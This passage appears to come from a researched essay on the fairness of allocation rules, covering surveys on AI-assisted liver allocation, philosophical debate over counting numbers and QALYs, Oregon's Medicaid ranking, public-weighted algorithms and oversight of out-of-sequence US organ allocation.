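The 69.2% comes from a question about AI alone. The researchers didn't offer a human alternative because earlier studies had found that people prefer humans when given the choice, and they acknowledged that this may have produced more positive answers. In a separate question, they asked a random half of the sample which facts about a patient an AI should consider, and the other half which facts a transplant committee should consider. The answers were almost the same. Both groups wanted urgency, likely survival, life years gained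 and age to count, and most people in both thought gender and social disadvantage irrelevant. Changing the decision-maker therefore did not noticeably change the objective people wanted, although with about 86 people in each group the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences.

Most respondents expected AI to be more consistent than humans (89%) and less biased (82%), but most also expected it to dehumanise health care (61.6%) and to be less likely to consider the details of a case (73.3%). The worry about dehumanisation was the best predictor of finding AI unacceptable. The belief that AI is less biased was a weaker predictor, but it is the easiest to overturn with evidence, as Amsterdam's fraud model and the British liver score show. Because most respondents expected impartiality, the 69.2% might be lower among people who had read about either case.

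### Reasons, appeals and overrides

Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* reports an online experiment in which 4,250 participants considered decisions about where to settle refugees, who gets a daycare place and whom a university admits. Giving reasons for the decisions made them seem fairer and helped close the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human ones.

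The liver survey seems to suggest that explanations matter less. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked people to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, accuracy came first and being able to understand the decision came fourth, ahead only of empathy. The results are compatible because the survey asked what matters most in the abstract, while the experiment measured the effect of getting reasons. People may not value an explanation much until they need one, as Sarah Meredith did while she waited for a liver.

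Dong and colleagues told some of their British respondents that claimants could seek redress if they thought a rejection unfair. These respondents were more likely to believe that an appeal was possible, but surprisingly, the information had no statistically significant effect on their choice between public servants and AI, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. One explanation is that people care little about appeals when comparing systems in general, but a great deal once their own claim has been rejected. The experiment could not test this because it did not involve rejecting anyone's claim. It also measured whether people preferred AI to officials, which would not reveal a wish for appeals that applied equally to both.

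Support for a human override is much stronger, with 87.2% in the liver survey agreeing that a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI. But a human's presence may not be enough by itself to reassure people. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that how fair people thought an algorithmic decision was depended on who intervened, because this affected how able and honest that person seemed. An official with neither the time nor the knowledge to question a score might therefore reassure few people.

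### What people do when they have something to lose

Most of these respondents had nothing at stake. They chose between strangers, often in the role of a doctor or an adviser, and could take as long as they liked. Wilkinson and colleagues asked people to choose a policy for a relative who would need a ventilator, without knowing whether the relative would have the better or the worse chance of survival, and 90% wanted to treat the patient with the better chance. They also describe an American experiment in which older people did not at first favour giving ventilators to the young, but did after imagining that they did not know which of two patients they would be. Real families know which patient is theirs, and people who would agree to a rule in advance may object when it goes against them, as the claimants' greater aversion to AI also suggests.

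Keßler and Krumpal recruited through a paid survey site and asked all their questions in English, as did Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, so their samples probably include few people like the migrant mothers with poor Dutch whom Rotterdam's fraud model tended to score highest. The representative samples used by Kaiser and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues are better on this point, but a national average still gives little weight to a small group that bears most of the risk.

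Actions are better evidence than survey answers in one respect, because they have consequences. In the liver survey, 18 of 172 people (10.5%) said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated them. The researchers noted that some of the 18 might not have donated anyway. Removals from US organ donor registries, including those in 2025, show people actually withdrawing. Neergaard (2026), in *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures*, reports a spike in removals around the country after news coverage of Kentucky patients who had shown signs of life while staff were still planning to retrieve their organs. In one case, from 2021, the donation organisation allegedly pressed a hospital to go ahead although a patient was waking up from a drug overdose. The surgeries did not take place and the man survived. In August 2026 the government moved to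 shut down the organisation's successor, which said it would appeal.

These people feared for their own safety as donors, a concern unrelated to totals or algorithms. Other motives may also have played a part. Someone who knew how many organs were going to patients outside the official ranking might have left the registry because the network was not following its own rule, and a count of removals cannot separate the two motives. Even so, the episode is a reason not to treat the 10.5% as a forecast. Whether people stay on a registry depends on their trust in the whole system, and a failure in one part of it can reduce the supply of organs whatever formula ranks the patients.

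Only potential donors can protest by leaving a donor registry. A patient who objects to the ranking formula can leave the waiting list only by giving up the chance of a transplant, and a benefit claimant who objects to a fraud score can escape it only by giving up the benefit. Few people will do either, so the number who stay is weak evidence that they accept the rule.

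## Is it fair to choose whoever adds most to the total?

It is usually fair for a public body to save the larger number of people when each has about as much to lose. It is harder to defend adding up small benefits to many people until they outweigh one person's life, or counting a year of a disabled person's life as less than a full year. Surveys cannot settle these questions, because a majority can favour an unfair rule. Philosophers have argued about them since the 1970s, and Oregon faced most of them in 1990, when it tried to rank nearly every medical treatment by formula.

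### Should the numbers count?

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the American philosopher Taurek imagined someone who owns a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people would treat the five. Taurek would toss a coin, even if the choice were between David and fifty people.

Taurek considered a choice between saving five people and saving one, David. He argued that the five deaths would be worse for the five, but David's death would be worse for David, and nobody would lose five lives. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Someone rescuing valuable objects from a fire should save five rather than one because the objects matter for their value to the rescuer, whereas a person's death matters mainly because of what that person loses.

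This is a radical version of a common complaint against maximising, that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. A patient who endures an unpleasant treatment to live longer gets the extra years herself. In the earlier example of three patients and one treatment, Ben would gain two years, but if the treatment goes to Cal, who would gain seven, Ben gets nothing from those years.

Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, so someone who cared about David's survival as much as he does could give it to him too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, challenged this step with a case in which a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger may be entitled to save their own arm, because they would bear the loss. The bystander would lose nothing, and so lacks that excuse for letting the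 first stranger die. Parfit's reply is even stronger when applied to public bodies, since a transplant service has no personal ties to the patients on its waiting list.

Parfit bases his argument for counting numbers on equality. If everyone's survival has the same weight, each extra person adds to the total, so five people count for more than one. On this view, saving the five does not treat David as less valuable than any of them.

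The philosopher T. M. Scanlon looked for a reason to save more people that did not involve adding up their losses. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ada or Bo, who have equal claims, and tosses a coin. Then Cy joins Bo, so the rescuer can save either Ada or both Bo and Cy. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, Cy can fairly complain that his presence made no difference. Scanlon concluded that Ada's claim balances Bo's and that Cy's breaks the tie. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) notes that Scanlon and the philosopher Michael Otsuka disagree about whether this argument relies on aggregation after all. Cy's claim alone would only balance Ada's, so it seems to be decisive only in combination with Bo's.

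Even if Otsuka is right, the argument supports counting people only when those on each side stand to lose about the same amount. It gives no reason to let Ada die to spare other people a toothache, however many of them there are, because no toothache balances a life.

### Choosing without knowing your place

The economist John Harsanyi defended choosing whoever adds most to the total by asking which rule people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. If they had an equal chance of being anyone, they would want the rule with the best expected result. In Taurek's case, they would compare three methods.

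| Method | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Chance for someone who could be any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted lottery, with each group's chance in proportion to its size | 17% | 83% | 72% |

Saving the five is best for a person who is equally likely to be any of the six. John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they would have grounds to assume equal chances. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst outcome, a principle called *maximin*. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under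 maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off but will live only a few more months. But Rawls had meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, and had written that it did not apply to a doctor choosing between patients.

Taurek accepted part of the argument from ignorance. He imagined a coastguard captain who can evacuate either end of a volcanic island, with many people at the north end and a few at the south. The ship belongs to all of them, and if nobody had known in advance where they would be, they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group. The captain may therefore sail north. But if the islanders already know that most of them live in the north, the southerners have no such reason to agree, because the policy gives them a worse deal for the same contribution.

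Many people affected by allocation rules are in the southerners' position. Disabled people who read the ventilator protocols in 2020 could see that their points would put them behind others, while a healthy adult who might catch the virus knew much less about where they would rank. The argument from ignorance still applies to people who know where they rank, since they can ask what they would have chosen without that knowledge. But nobody can truthfully tell them that they agreed to the rule, or that it was in their interests.

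Age is a special case because nearly everyone is young and later old. Norman Daniels, who helped devise the test of accountability for reasonableness, has argued that a rule favouring the young can treat people equally over a whole lifetime, because each person gains from it at 25 and loses at 65. This argument does not apply to people who are already in their fifties when the rule changes, such as Clive Grawe, the traffic engineer who spoke against allocating American kidneys by life years gained. They would have lost priority without ever having benefited from the rule.

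### Would a lottery be fairer?

A lottery gives a chance to people whom a maximising rule would always leave out. Broome (1998) argued in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. But he thought the rescuer should save the five without a toss, because the greater good overrides fairness. So someone can accept that David has a fair complaint and still think the five should get the drug.

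According to *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* (Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, 2014), Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a weighted lottery is the next best thing because it gives people with stronger claims a better chance. Suppose the strength of a claim is proportional to the number of years the treatment would add, and that Ana would gain three years, Ben two and Cal seven. Ana would then get a 25% chance, Ben 17% and Cal 58%. The average gain would be 5.2 years, compared with 4 for an equal lottery and 7 for always choosing Cal.

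Choosing the weights is the hard part, and Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the strength of a claim is almost impossible to calculate. If need counted as well as benefit, Ben, who will die soonest, might have the best chance. A committee setting the weights would face the same disputes as one setting a points score. Fairness in Broome's sense also cannot be the only aim. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get nothing.

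The version of the weighted lottery in the table above gives each group a chance in proportion to its size. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends it as fair, while Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that it fails to respect people equally. Taurek could hardly accept it, since David's chance would be a fifth of anyone else's. In its favour, David keeps some chance, and an average of 4.3 people survive, compared with 3 after a coin toss and 5 if the rescuer always saves the five. None of these arguments establishes how many lives a small chance for David is worth.

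### Oregon ranks everything

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, was then refused a bone marrow transplant, which caused a public outcry. Legislators decided to cover everyone below the poverty line, which would raise the number eligible from 130,000 to 210,000. They planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments, and in 1989 they created a commission to rank treatments by importance.

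The commission's first method, tested in May 1990, was a formula:

cost per quality-adjusted life year = C ÷ (NB × D)

*C* is the cost of the treatment, *NB* is the improvement in quality of life, and *D* is how many years it lasts. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a number between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (good health). Treatments with the lowest cost per QALY went to the top of the list, and the state would fund treatments in order until the money ran out.

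In a 1992 report, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, worked through the example of surgery for children with chronic ear infections. Terdal (2024) sent the report to Oregon's legislature in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. Clinicians estimated patients' condition after five years, and the commission turned this into an average quality of life of 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it. The improvement of 0.241 over 69 years comes to 16.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). At US$1,500 per operation, each QALY costs about US$90.

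Baker (1999), in lecture notes on the episode, gives the equivalent cost per QALY for an appendectomy as US$122. The formula would therefore put ear surgery ahead of an operation that prevents death. But that result depends heavily on an estimate that 15% of untreated children would die within five years, compared with 1% of treated ones. The 15% looks far too high for an ear infection. If ear surgery saved no lives and the children expected to die without it would have been healthy anyway, it would cost about US$215 per QALY, and the appendectomy would go first.

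Better data would not remove the conflict altogether. The list ranked dental caps nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother. Baker reports the defence made by David Eddy, a doctor and health economist, that critics were overlooking cost, because the state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

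| | One operation | One dental cap | 105 dental caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | US$4,200 | US$40 | US$4,200 |
| Gain in QALYs | 35 | ⅓ | 35 |
| Cost per QALY | US$120 | US$120 | US$120 |

If the price of a tooth cap fell to US$30, caps would rank first and Oregon would fund them before the operation. If the money ran out before it reached the operation, a woman could die so that 140 people could have their teeth capped.

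The commissioners, doctors and lay people alike, rejected the list. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the programme, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. Eddy thought that a surprising ranking was no proof of error, since a formula that only confirmed what people already believed would be pointless. But he also accepted that saving a life matters to people other than the patient, and suggested that the surveys should measure this. Philosophers call the urge to save an identifiable person in danger, almost regardless of cost, the *rule of rescue*.

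The list was a poor test of the principle because the data were bad. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared it with published cost-effectiveness studies and found a correlation of −0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One of the later lists, which did not rely on the formula, had a correlation of +0.39.

### Categories first, arithmetic second

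For its second attempt, published in May 1991, the commission put 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories. It ranked the categories by their value to society, their value to a person at risk, and whether basic care had to include them. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that made little or no difference came last. The commission then ranked the treatments within each category by expected improvement in quality of life, and moved many by hand. Nearly a quarter moved at least 100 places.

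The new order resembled Scanlon's view. Many capped teeth could no longer outrank a life-saving operation because caps were cheap, but numbers and costs could still influence the order of comparable treatments. However, doctors who reviewed a sample for the Office of Technology Assessment thought that up to one in five treatments had been placed in a debatable category. The hand adjustments also made the list harder to predict from any stated principle.

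The legislature funded the first 587 treatments on the list. DiPrete and Coffman later reported that this saved only about 10% of the cost of funding the whole list, partly because expensive care often ranked high.

### What is a year with a disability worth?

In August 1992 the federal government refused to let Oregon use the list, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act. Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, wrote that the list "in substantial part values the life of a person with a disability less".

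The charge concerned a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, which had produced the quality weights. Respondents rated symptoms and limitations on a scale from 0 to 100. Using a walker or wheelchair without help lowered a year's value by 0.373, so saving the life of someone who then spent ten years in a wheelchair would add about 6.3 QALYs instead of 10. People who had experienced a problem often rated it as less severe than people who had not. The survey was also unreliable, since more than a third of respondents gave inconsistent answers. On average, people also rated stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea as almost exactly as bad as severe burns over large areas of the body.

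Oregon's lawyers did not deny the bias but said it had a limited effect. The government disagreed, because replacing the survey values with a constant would have moved more than 120 treatments at least 30 places on the list. The government also objected that the list covered liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis came from drinking, although the operation worked about as well for both.

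The government approved a revised plan on 19 March 1993, after the commission had removed the survey data. Robert Kaplan, who had developed the quality scale, objected that without it the list undervalued treatments that improved a disabled person's life without saving it or curing the disability. A treatment that raises someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, for example, adds two QALYs but no life years. Removing the quality weights protects disabled people in decisions about whose life to save, but can hurt them in decisions about which treatments to offer.

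The British philosopher John Harris made the best-known moral case against QALYs in the 1980s. He called their effect on disabled people *double jeopardy*, because someone who has already had the bad luck of a disability would also get lower priority for life-saving treatment. He also objected to counting life years, which favours the young. In his view, everyone who wants to go on living has the same stake in doing so, however long they have left. He accepted QALYs for choosing between treatments for one patient, who would get both the benefits and the burdens.

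Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 that someone who did not know whether they would become disabled would want a health service to count quality as well as length of life. Such a person might accept a lower chance of being rescued if disabled in return for a higher chance if healthy. This is Harsanyi's argument again, and it has the same weakness. People born with a disability have never been in that state of ignorance, and the rule would give them a lower chance of rescue than other people.

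Harris's position is hard to accept in full, because if length of life never mattered, a patient with a month to live would have the same claim to an organ as one with thirty years. His objection to the quality weights is stronger, because a wheelchair user who dies loses their whole future, just as anyone else does. Even accurate weights would measure only how people rate a state of health, not how much a person in that state would lose by dying.

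The dispute continued in Oregon in 2024, when a committee of the state's House of Representatives backed a bill to ban QALYs from the list. Terdal, a volunteer health advocate who had also worked on the subject for a federal disability agency, cited the 1992 documents in support of the bill.

### Combining principles

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel proposed combining several principles in what they called the *complete lives system*. It considers saving the most lives, each patient's prognosis and priority for younger people who have not yet had a full life, and it uses lotteries for close cases. In an emergency, it can also favour people whose work would save others. Adolescents and young adults rank above babies, partly because they have already begun to carry out plans for their lives. The system does not use quality weights.

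The system avoids the worst results of applying any one principle alone. A young patient who would gain very little need not get priority over an older patient who would gain a lot, and a very sick patient does not get priority automatically. But the proposal does not specify how much weight each principle gets, and the result in most hard cases depends on those weights. Harris's objection about age also applies to the system, though a person who dies at 20 has had less of life than one who dies at 70, whatever each still wants.

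In its later method, from 2006, Oregon's commission gave maternity care a weight of 100 and inconsequential care a weight of 1, with seven other types of care in between. It also scored each treatment for healthy years, suffering, effects on other people, how vulnerable the patients were and how well the treatment worked. It used cost only to break ties. A formula can therefore include fairness, but only if somebody first decides how much vulnerability should count relative to suffering.

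### Which objections hold up?

A rule that saves more lives, counting each as one, does not treat anyone as worth less than anyone else. It is a mistake to object that ventilator triage does this merely because it follows such a rule. The objection is right if the rule lowers a patient's priority because they use a wheelchair or have a diagnosis that has little to do with surviving the present illness. Even someone who cared only about saving the most lives would have to reject lowering priority for such a diagnosis.

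Oregon's calculation weighed many dental caps against one operation, so critics who compared one cap with one operation had misread it. Their conclusion was still reasonable, because each person with a broken tooth had far less at stake than the woman who might die. The same reasoning applies to benefit fraud. Amsterdam hoped its fraud score would save €2.4 million a year, less than €3 per resident, while an innocent applicant might face an unannounced home visit. The savings could pay for services that matter a great deal to some people, so the comparison does not rule out every investigation, but it counts against intrusive checks that recover little.

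Oregon's list ranked treatments and did not score individual patients, so a disabled patient with appendicitis had the same priority as anyone else with appendicitis. However, the federal government was right that the list undervalued treatments that left people alive but disabled.

Young British liver patients were right to object to the score's five-year limit, which left out later years of life, but this was not an objection to adding up life years. American kidney patients in their fifties objected to a rule that did count those later years. They were right that they would lose a priority they had planned around, and this was reason at least to phase the change in. But it did not show that a kidney does as much good in someone who will live ten years as in someone who will live thirty.

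The hardest disagreements are about amounts. Reasonable people differ over how many extra years of life justify passing over a sicker patient, how much age should count, and whether someone with poor odds should keep some chance of treatment. Philosophical argument can rule out some answers, such as the view that capping enough teeth outweighs saving a life, but it does not supply the numbers an allocation formula needs.

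## Which safeguards won acceptance, and which did not?

Publishing a rule and consulting people about it helped most when officials could still change the rule and somebody could make them do so. Rights of appeal achieved little when the authority ignored the rulings. In the United States, transplant staff overrode the official ranking so often that the government stepped in. European law will require stronger safeguards for AI systems that decide on benefits or emergency triage, but most will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

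### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised *accountability for reasonableness* in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments and patients doubted their right to refuse. Daniels and Sabin expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about how much priority the sickest should get, or how much the number of lives should count. They therefore looked for a procedure whose results even the losers might accept. It has four conditions:

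- Publicity: the authority publishes its decisions and its reasons.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as bearing on how to meet needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the authority can change the rule in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the authority meets the other three conditions.

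NHS Blood and Transplant publicised the facts that go into the British liver score, which partly satisfies the publicity condition. The designers chose the five-year limit because the data were readily available, but a 31-year-old on the list could hardly accept that as a reason to ignore the rest of her life, so the relevance condition is in doubt. She could not appeal, and no outside body made the service respond to the patient group that had warned about the limit in 2015.

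None of the four conditions requires the people affected to help choose the rule. An insurer could meet them all by publishing its reasons and hearing appeals, without asking any patients what it should aim for.

| Rule | Who chose the objective | Was the rule public? | Could people appeal? | What forced change | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ventilator protocols | State bodies, hospitals and their advisers | In 26 states by May 2020, but some hospitals kept theirs private | In New York and Pittsburgh, only over procedure or arithmetic | Disability complaints to the federal government | States revised plans that hospitals hardly ever used |
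| American kidney formula (LYFT) | The transplant network | Yes, with forecasts of who would gain and lose | People could object at forums before adoption | Patients' objections, complexity and legal advice | The network kept a queue, with survival matching for the best kidneys |
| British liver score | A working group of the transplant service | The inputs were, but not the effect on young adults | No | Monitoring, patient groups and press reports | A review proposed a score for need, with no start date |
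| Robodebt | Ministers and officials | Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal | Yes, but the government did not change its method after losing | A test case in court | The government cancelled the debts and paid compensation |
| SyRI, the Dutch fraud model | The Dutch government | No | The state did not have to tell people about a risk report | A lawsuit by civil liberties groups and a trade union federation | A court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life |
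| Amsterdam's fraud score | City officials | Auditors and journalists could examine it | Benefit recipients objected but could not stop the pilot | The city's own test results | The city abandoned it |

The kidney network came closest to meeting all four conditions, and its rule has lasted since 2014. Amsterdam also did well on publicity but ended up with no rule. That outcome does not count against the city's safeguards, because an honest test will sometimes show that the authority should not use a rule.

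Authorities most often failed to meet the enforcement condition. New York published its ventilator guidelines, but they were voluntary. Robodebt continued for two and a half years after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected its income averaging. Legal duties were more effective in both countries, through disability law in the United States and a federal court case in Australia. But courts can enforce only duties that exist in law, and nothing in the British case suggests that a five-year horizon was unlawful.

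Six rules are a poor basis for generalising, especially since most became known through a dispute. Rules that work without controversy, perhaps because their safeguards are good, don't attract journalists or lawsuits. The table can therefore show how a safeguard failed, but it can't be used to estimate how often safeguards succeed.

### Learning a rule's weights from the public

Some researchers have gone beyond consultation and let people set a formula's weights. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with a service that delivers donated food to charities in Pittsburgh. Each participant built a computer model of their views, and the models then voted on where a donation should go. The researchers counted the votes with the *Borda rule*, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. If there were three possible destinations, for example, a model would give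 2 points to the one it ranked first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last.

| Model | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer driver, who prefers short trips | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Charity, which looks at need | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **3** |
| Total if the charity's vote counts three times | 2 | 6 | 7 |

With equal votes, the shelter gets the food. If the charity's vote counts three times, on the grounds that charities know most about hunger, the school gets it instead. Somebody still has to decide how much each group's vote counts, so the method shifts the argument about weights to the votes without settling it.

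Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues report that the process improved both the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of the food. It also revealed inconsistencies in how the service's staff made decisions. But a charity that misses one delivery may get the next, so the stakes were low compared with liver allocation, where a patient who misses out may die.

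Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who would donate one but is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, a computer arranges swaps between such pairs, and often several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between patients who differed in features such as age and drinking habits, and used the answers to break these ties. The public's preferences therefore affect who gets a kidney without reducing the number of transplants.

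A standard way to turn choices into weights is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each kind of patient a strength:

share of people who choose A over B = a ÷ (a + b)

where *a* and *b* are the two strengths. If 74% of people choose A, then A is 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.8 times, as strong as B. That is the share of British respondents who chose a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability, in the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues. An algorithm that faithfully learned weights from those answers would have built in the discrimination that disability organisations fought in 2020. Public weights therefore need legal limits, just as experts' weights do.

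People's answers also change from day to day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave volunteers 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, repeating a few of the choices every time. When nearly everyone agreed on a choice, the 82 participants in the larger of two studies gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On contested choices, participants across both studies changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. These changes were probably not misclicks, because people in the larger study had to confirm each choice in a pop-up and went back less than 2% of the time.

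In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited seven. They also differed in dependents, working hours and weight. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient, and a typical participant departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. If those departures were random noise, about 68% of people really favoured the first patient, and the model should make that patient 2.2 times as strong as the other instead of 1.7. Such noise makes a majority look smaller but doesn't reverse it. The problem is worse if people were changing their minds, because then there is no stable weight to find. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to one session often made different predictions from models fitted to another, which suggests that some people changed how they were deciding.

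A weighted sum may also misrepresent people's views. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. For example, someone might ignore one drink a day but count five heavily against a patient, whereas a weighted sum gives every extra drink the same weight. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgments. Averaging people's views also loses information. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted kidney choices better than a single model of the group. An allocation rule has to be the same for everyone, so it cannot use individual models directly.

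### Who gets asked

Authorities also decide whom to consult. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool that scores families when someone reports possible maltreatment to its child welfare hotline. The county's official documents describe meetings to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) identifies these stakeholders as agency staff, caseworkers, supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No official document records the county considering or rejecting what families told researchers in a separate project, published in 2019.

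The advocacy groups on that list may have spoken for families, so the county did not consult only itself. But the professionals would be using the scores that families were given. Amsterdam did consult people on benefits, but went ahead after the council representing them told it to stop. Consulting the people affected gives them little influence if the authority has already decided to build the system.

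### When a fair total drives a region away

Hospitals and regions, like patients, can refuse a rule. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models regions that could keep their donated organs or share them through a common list. Sharing cuts waste, because an organ that suits nobody at home may suit somebody elsewhere. But if the common list only maximises total benefit, a region with many donors can lose more organs than it gains.

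In Okada's example, the first region receives one organ in each period, and two patients join its list, one who would gain 2 units of benefit and one who would gain 1. The second region receives only one organ every five periods, but five patients who would gain 2 units and one who would gain 1 join its list in each period. Any waiting patient has a 90% chance of being compatible with an organ. The results below come from putting these numbers into Okada's formulas and assuming that the shared list breaks every tie in the first region's favour.

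| | Separate lists | Shared list that maximises total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Organs used | 72% | 99% |
| First region: high-gain patients who get a transplant | 40% | 45% |
| First region: low-gain patients who get a transplant | 26% | 2% |
| Second region: high-gain patients who get a transplant | 4% | 14% |
| Average benefit per patient in the first region | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Across both regions, the shared list produces about 38% more transplants and 62% more benefit. Yet the first region is about 14% worse off than it would be alone, because nearly all its low-gain patients now rank behind the second region's high-gain ones. Okada does not simulate regions leaving, but this loss gives the first region's hospitals and politicians a reason to pull out or resist joining. In the United States, people in the Midwest have complained about organs leaving the area.

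Okada also proves that some shared rule always makes every region better off than it would be alone. A shared system can copy what the separate lists would have done and then use the organs they would have wasted. The proposed algorithm finds approximately the largest total that leaves no region worse off. It turns the result into one priority list, and a lottery at registration decides which tier some patients join. The calculation assumes one type of organ, equal compatibility for everyone, and patients who all leave the list at the same rate, none of which is true of real transplants. But the result that every region can gain does not depend on equal compatibility.

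This protects regions but not individual patients. The first region's average could stay the same while its low-gain patients did worse, unless the designers added a guarantee for them too, which Okada's method allows. The idea is still useful for any aggregative rule that depends on voluntary participation, since accepting a slightly smaller total to keep everyone in the scheme may save more lives than aiming for a larger one and having the scheme collapse.

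### Overriding the ranking

The British liver scheme gave doctors no way to obtain a liver for a patient whose score was too low. American transplant staff, by contrast, could depart from the ranking too easily and with too little scrutiny.

In the United States, an *organ procurement organisation* is the local body that recovers organs from deceased donors. It is supposed to offer each organ to patients, through their hospitals, in the order of the national match run. *Allocation out of sequence* means offering or giving an organ to somebody else in a way the transplant network's policy does not allow. Staff record a code for each patient they skip, such as "donor medical urgency" or "other, specify".

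In 2024 procurement organisations skipped patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors, six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. There were 41,119 such transplants that year, so patients were skipped in roughly 7,800. The true number may be higher. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, a study of kidney transplants from 2021 to 2023, found that some procurement organisations used codes that concealed part of the practice.

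Defenders of skipping argue that it saves organs. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, and hospitals may repeatedly refuse an older or damaged one in the meantime. If ten hospitals in turn each take an hour to refuse a kidney, an eleventh that would have accepted it at the start may no longer want it. To avoid this, a coordinator may phone the eleventh hospital first.

OPTN responds in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* that the share of organs nobody used rose as skipping rose. This weakens the defence that skipping saves organs but does not refute it. Organs may have become harder to place for other reasons, in which case both figures would rise even if each skip saved a kidney. A better test would compare similar organs that staff did and did not offer out of order. Becker's Hospital Review also cites a New York Times report alleging that favouritism and convenience explained part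 of the increase in skipping.

On 21 February 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) ordered the network to act. HRSA (2025) told it that the federal rule on waste lets a hospital give an organ to another suitable patient only when the hospital has already received the organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it. The rule doesn't allow procurement organisations to skip people, and a hospital can't rely on it just by citing a general wish to avoid waste.

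The letter also shows that staff had been offering organs by text message and personal phone, outside the system that the network can audit. The network had updated its list of reasons for refusing organs only twice in 25 years. HRSA wanted a definition of an "offer", an audit of the "other, specify" code, and a public record of how often patients missed an organ because they were skipped.

A public dashboard followed in August 2025, tracking skipping by organisation and period. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* presents it as a way to enforce the rules and let families see whether the system is fair. The rate was 15.2% in June 2025. *Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards* reports that it fell by more than half in the months leading up to early 2026, which would put it below 10% if the fall was measured from either the 2024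 figure or June's. The network's board heard in April 2026 that skipping was still falling.

Nobody yet knows whether the crackdown reduced the supply of organs. Deceased-donor kidney transplants fell by 116 in 2025, and Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that deceased donations had not declined since 2012. But safety scandals in 2025 also led people to leave donor registries, so the fall can't be attributed to stricter rules.

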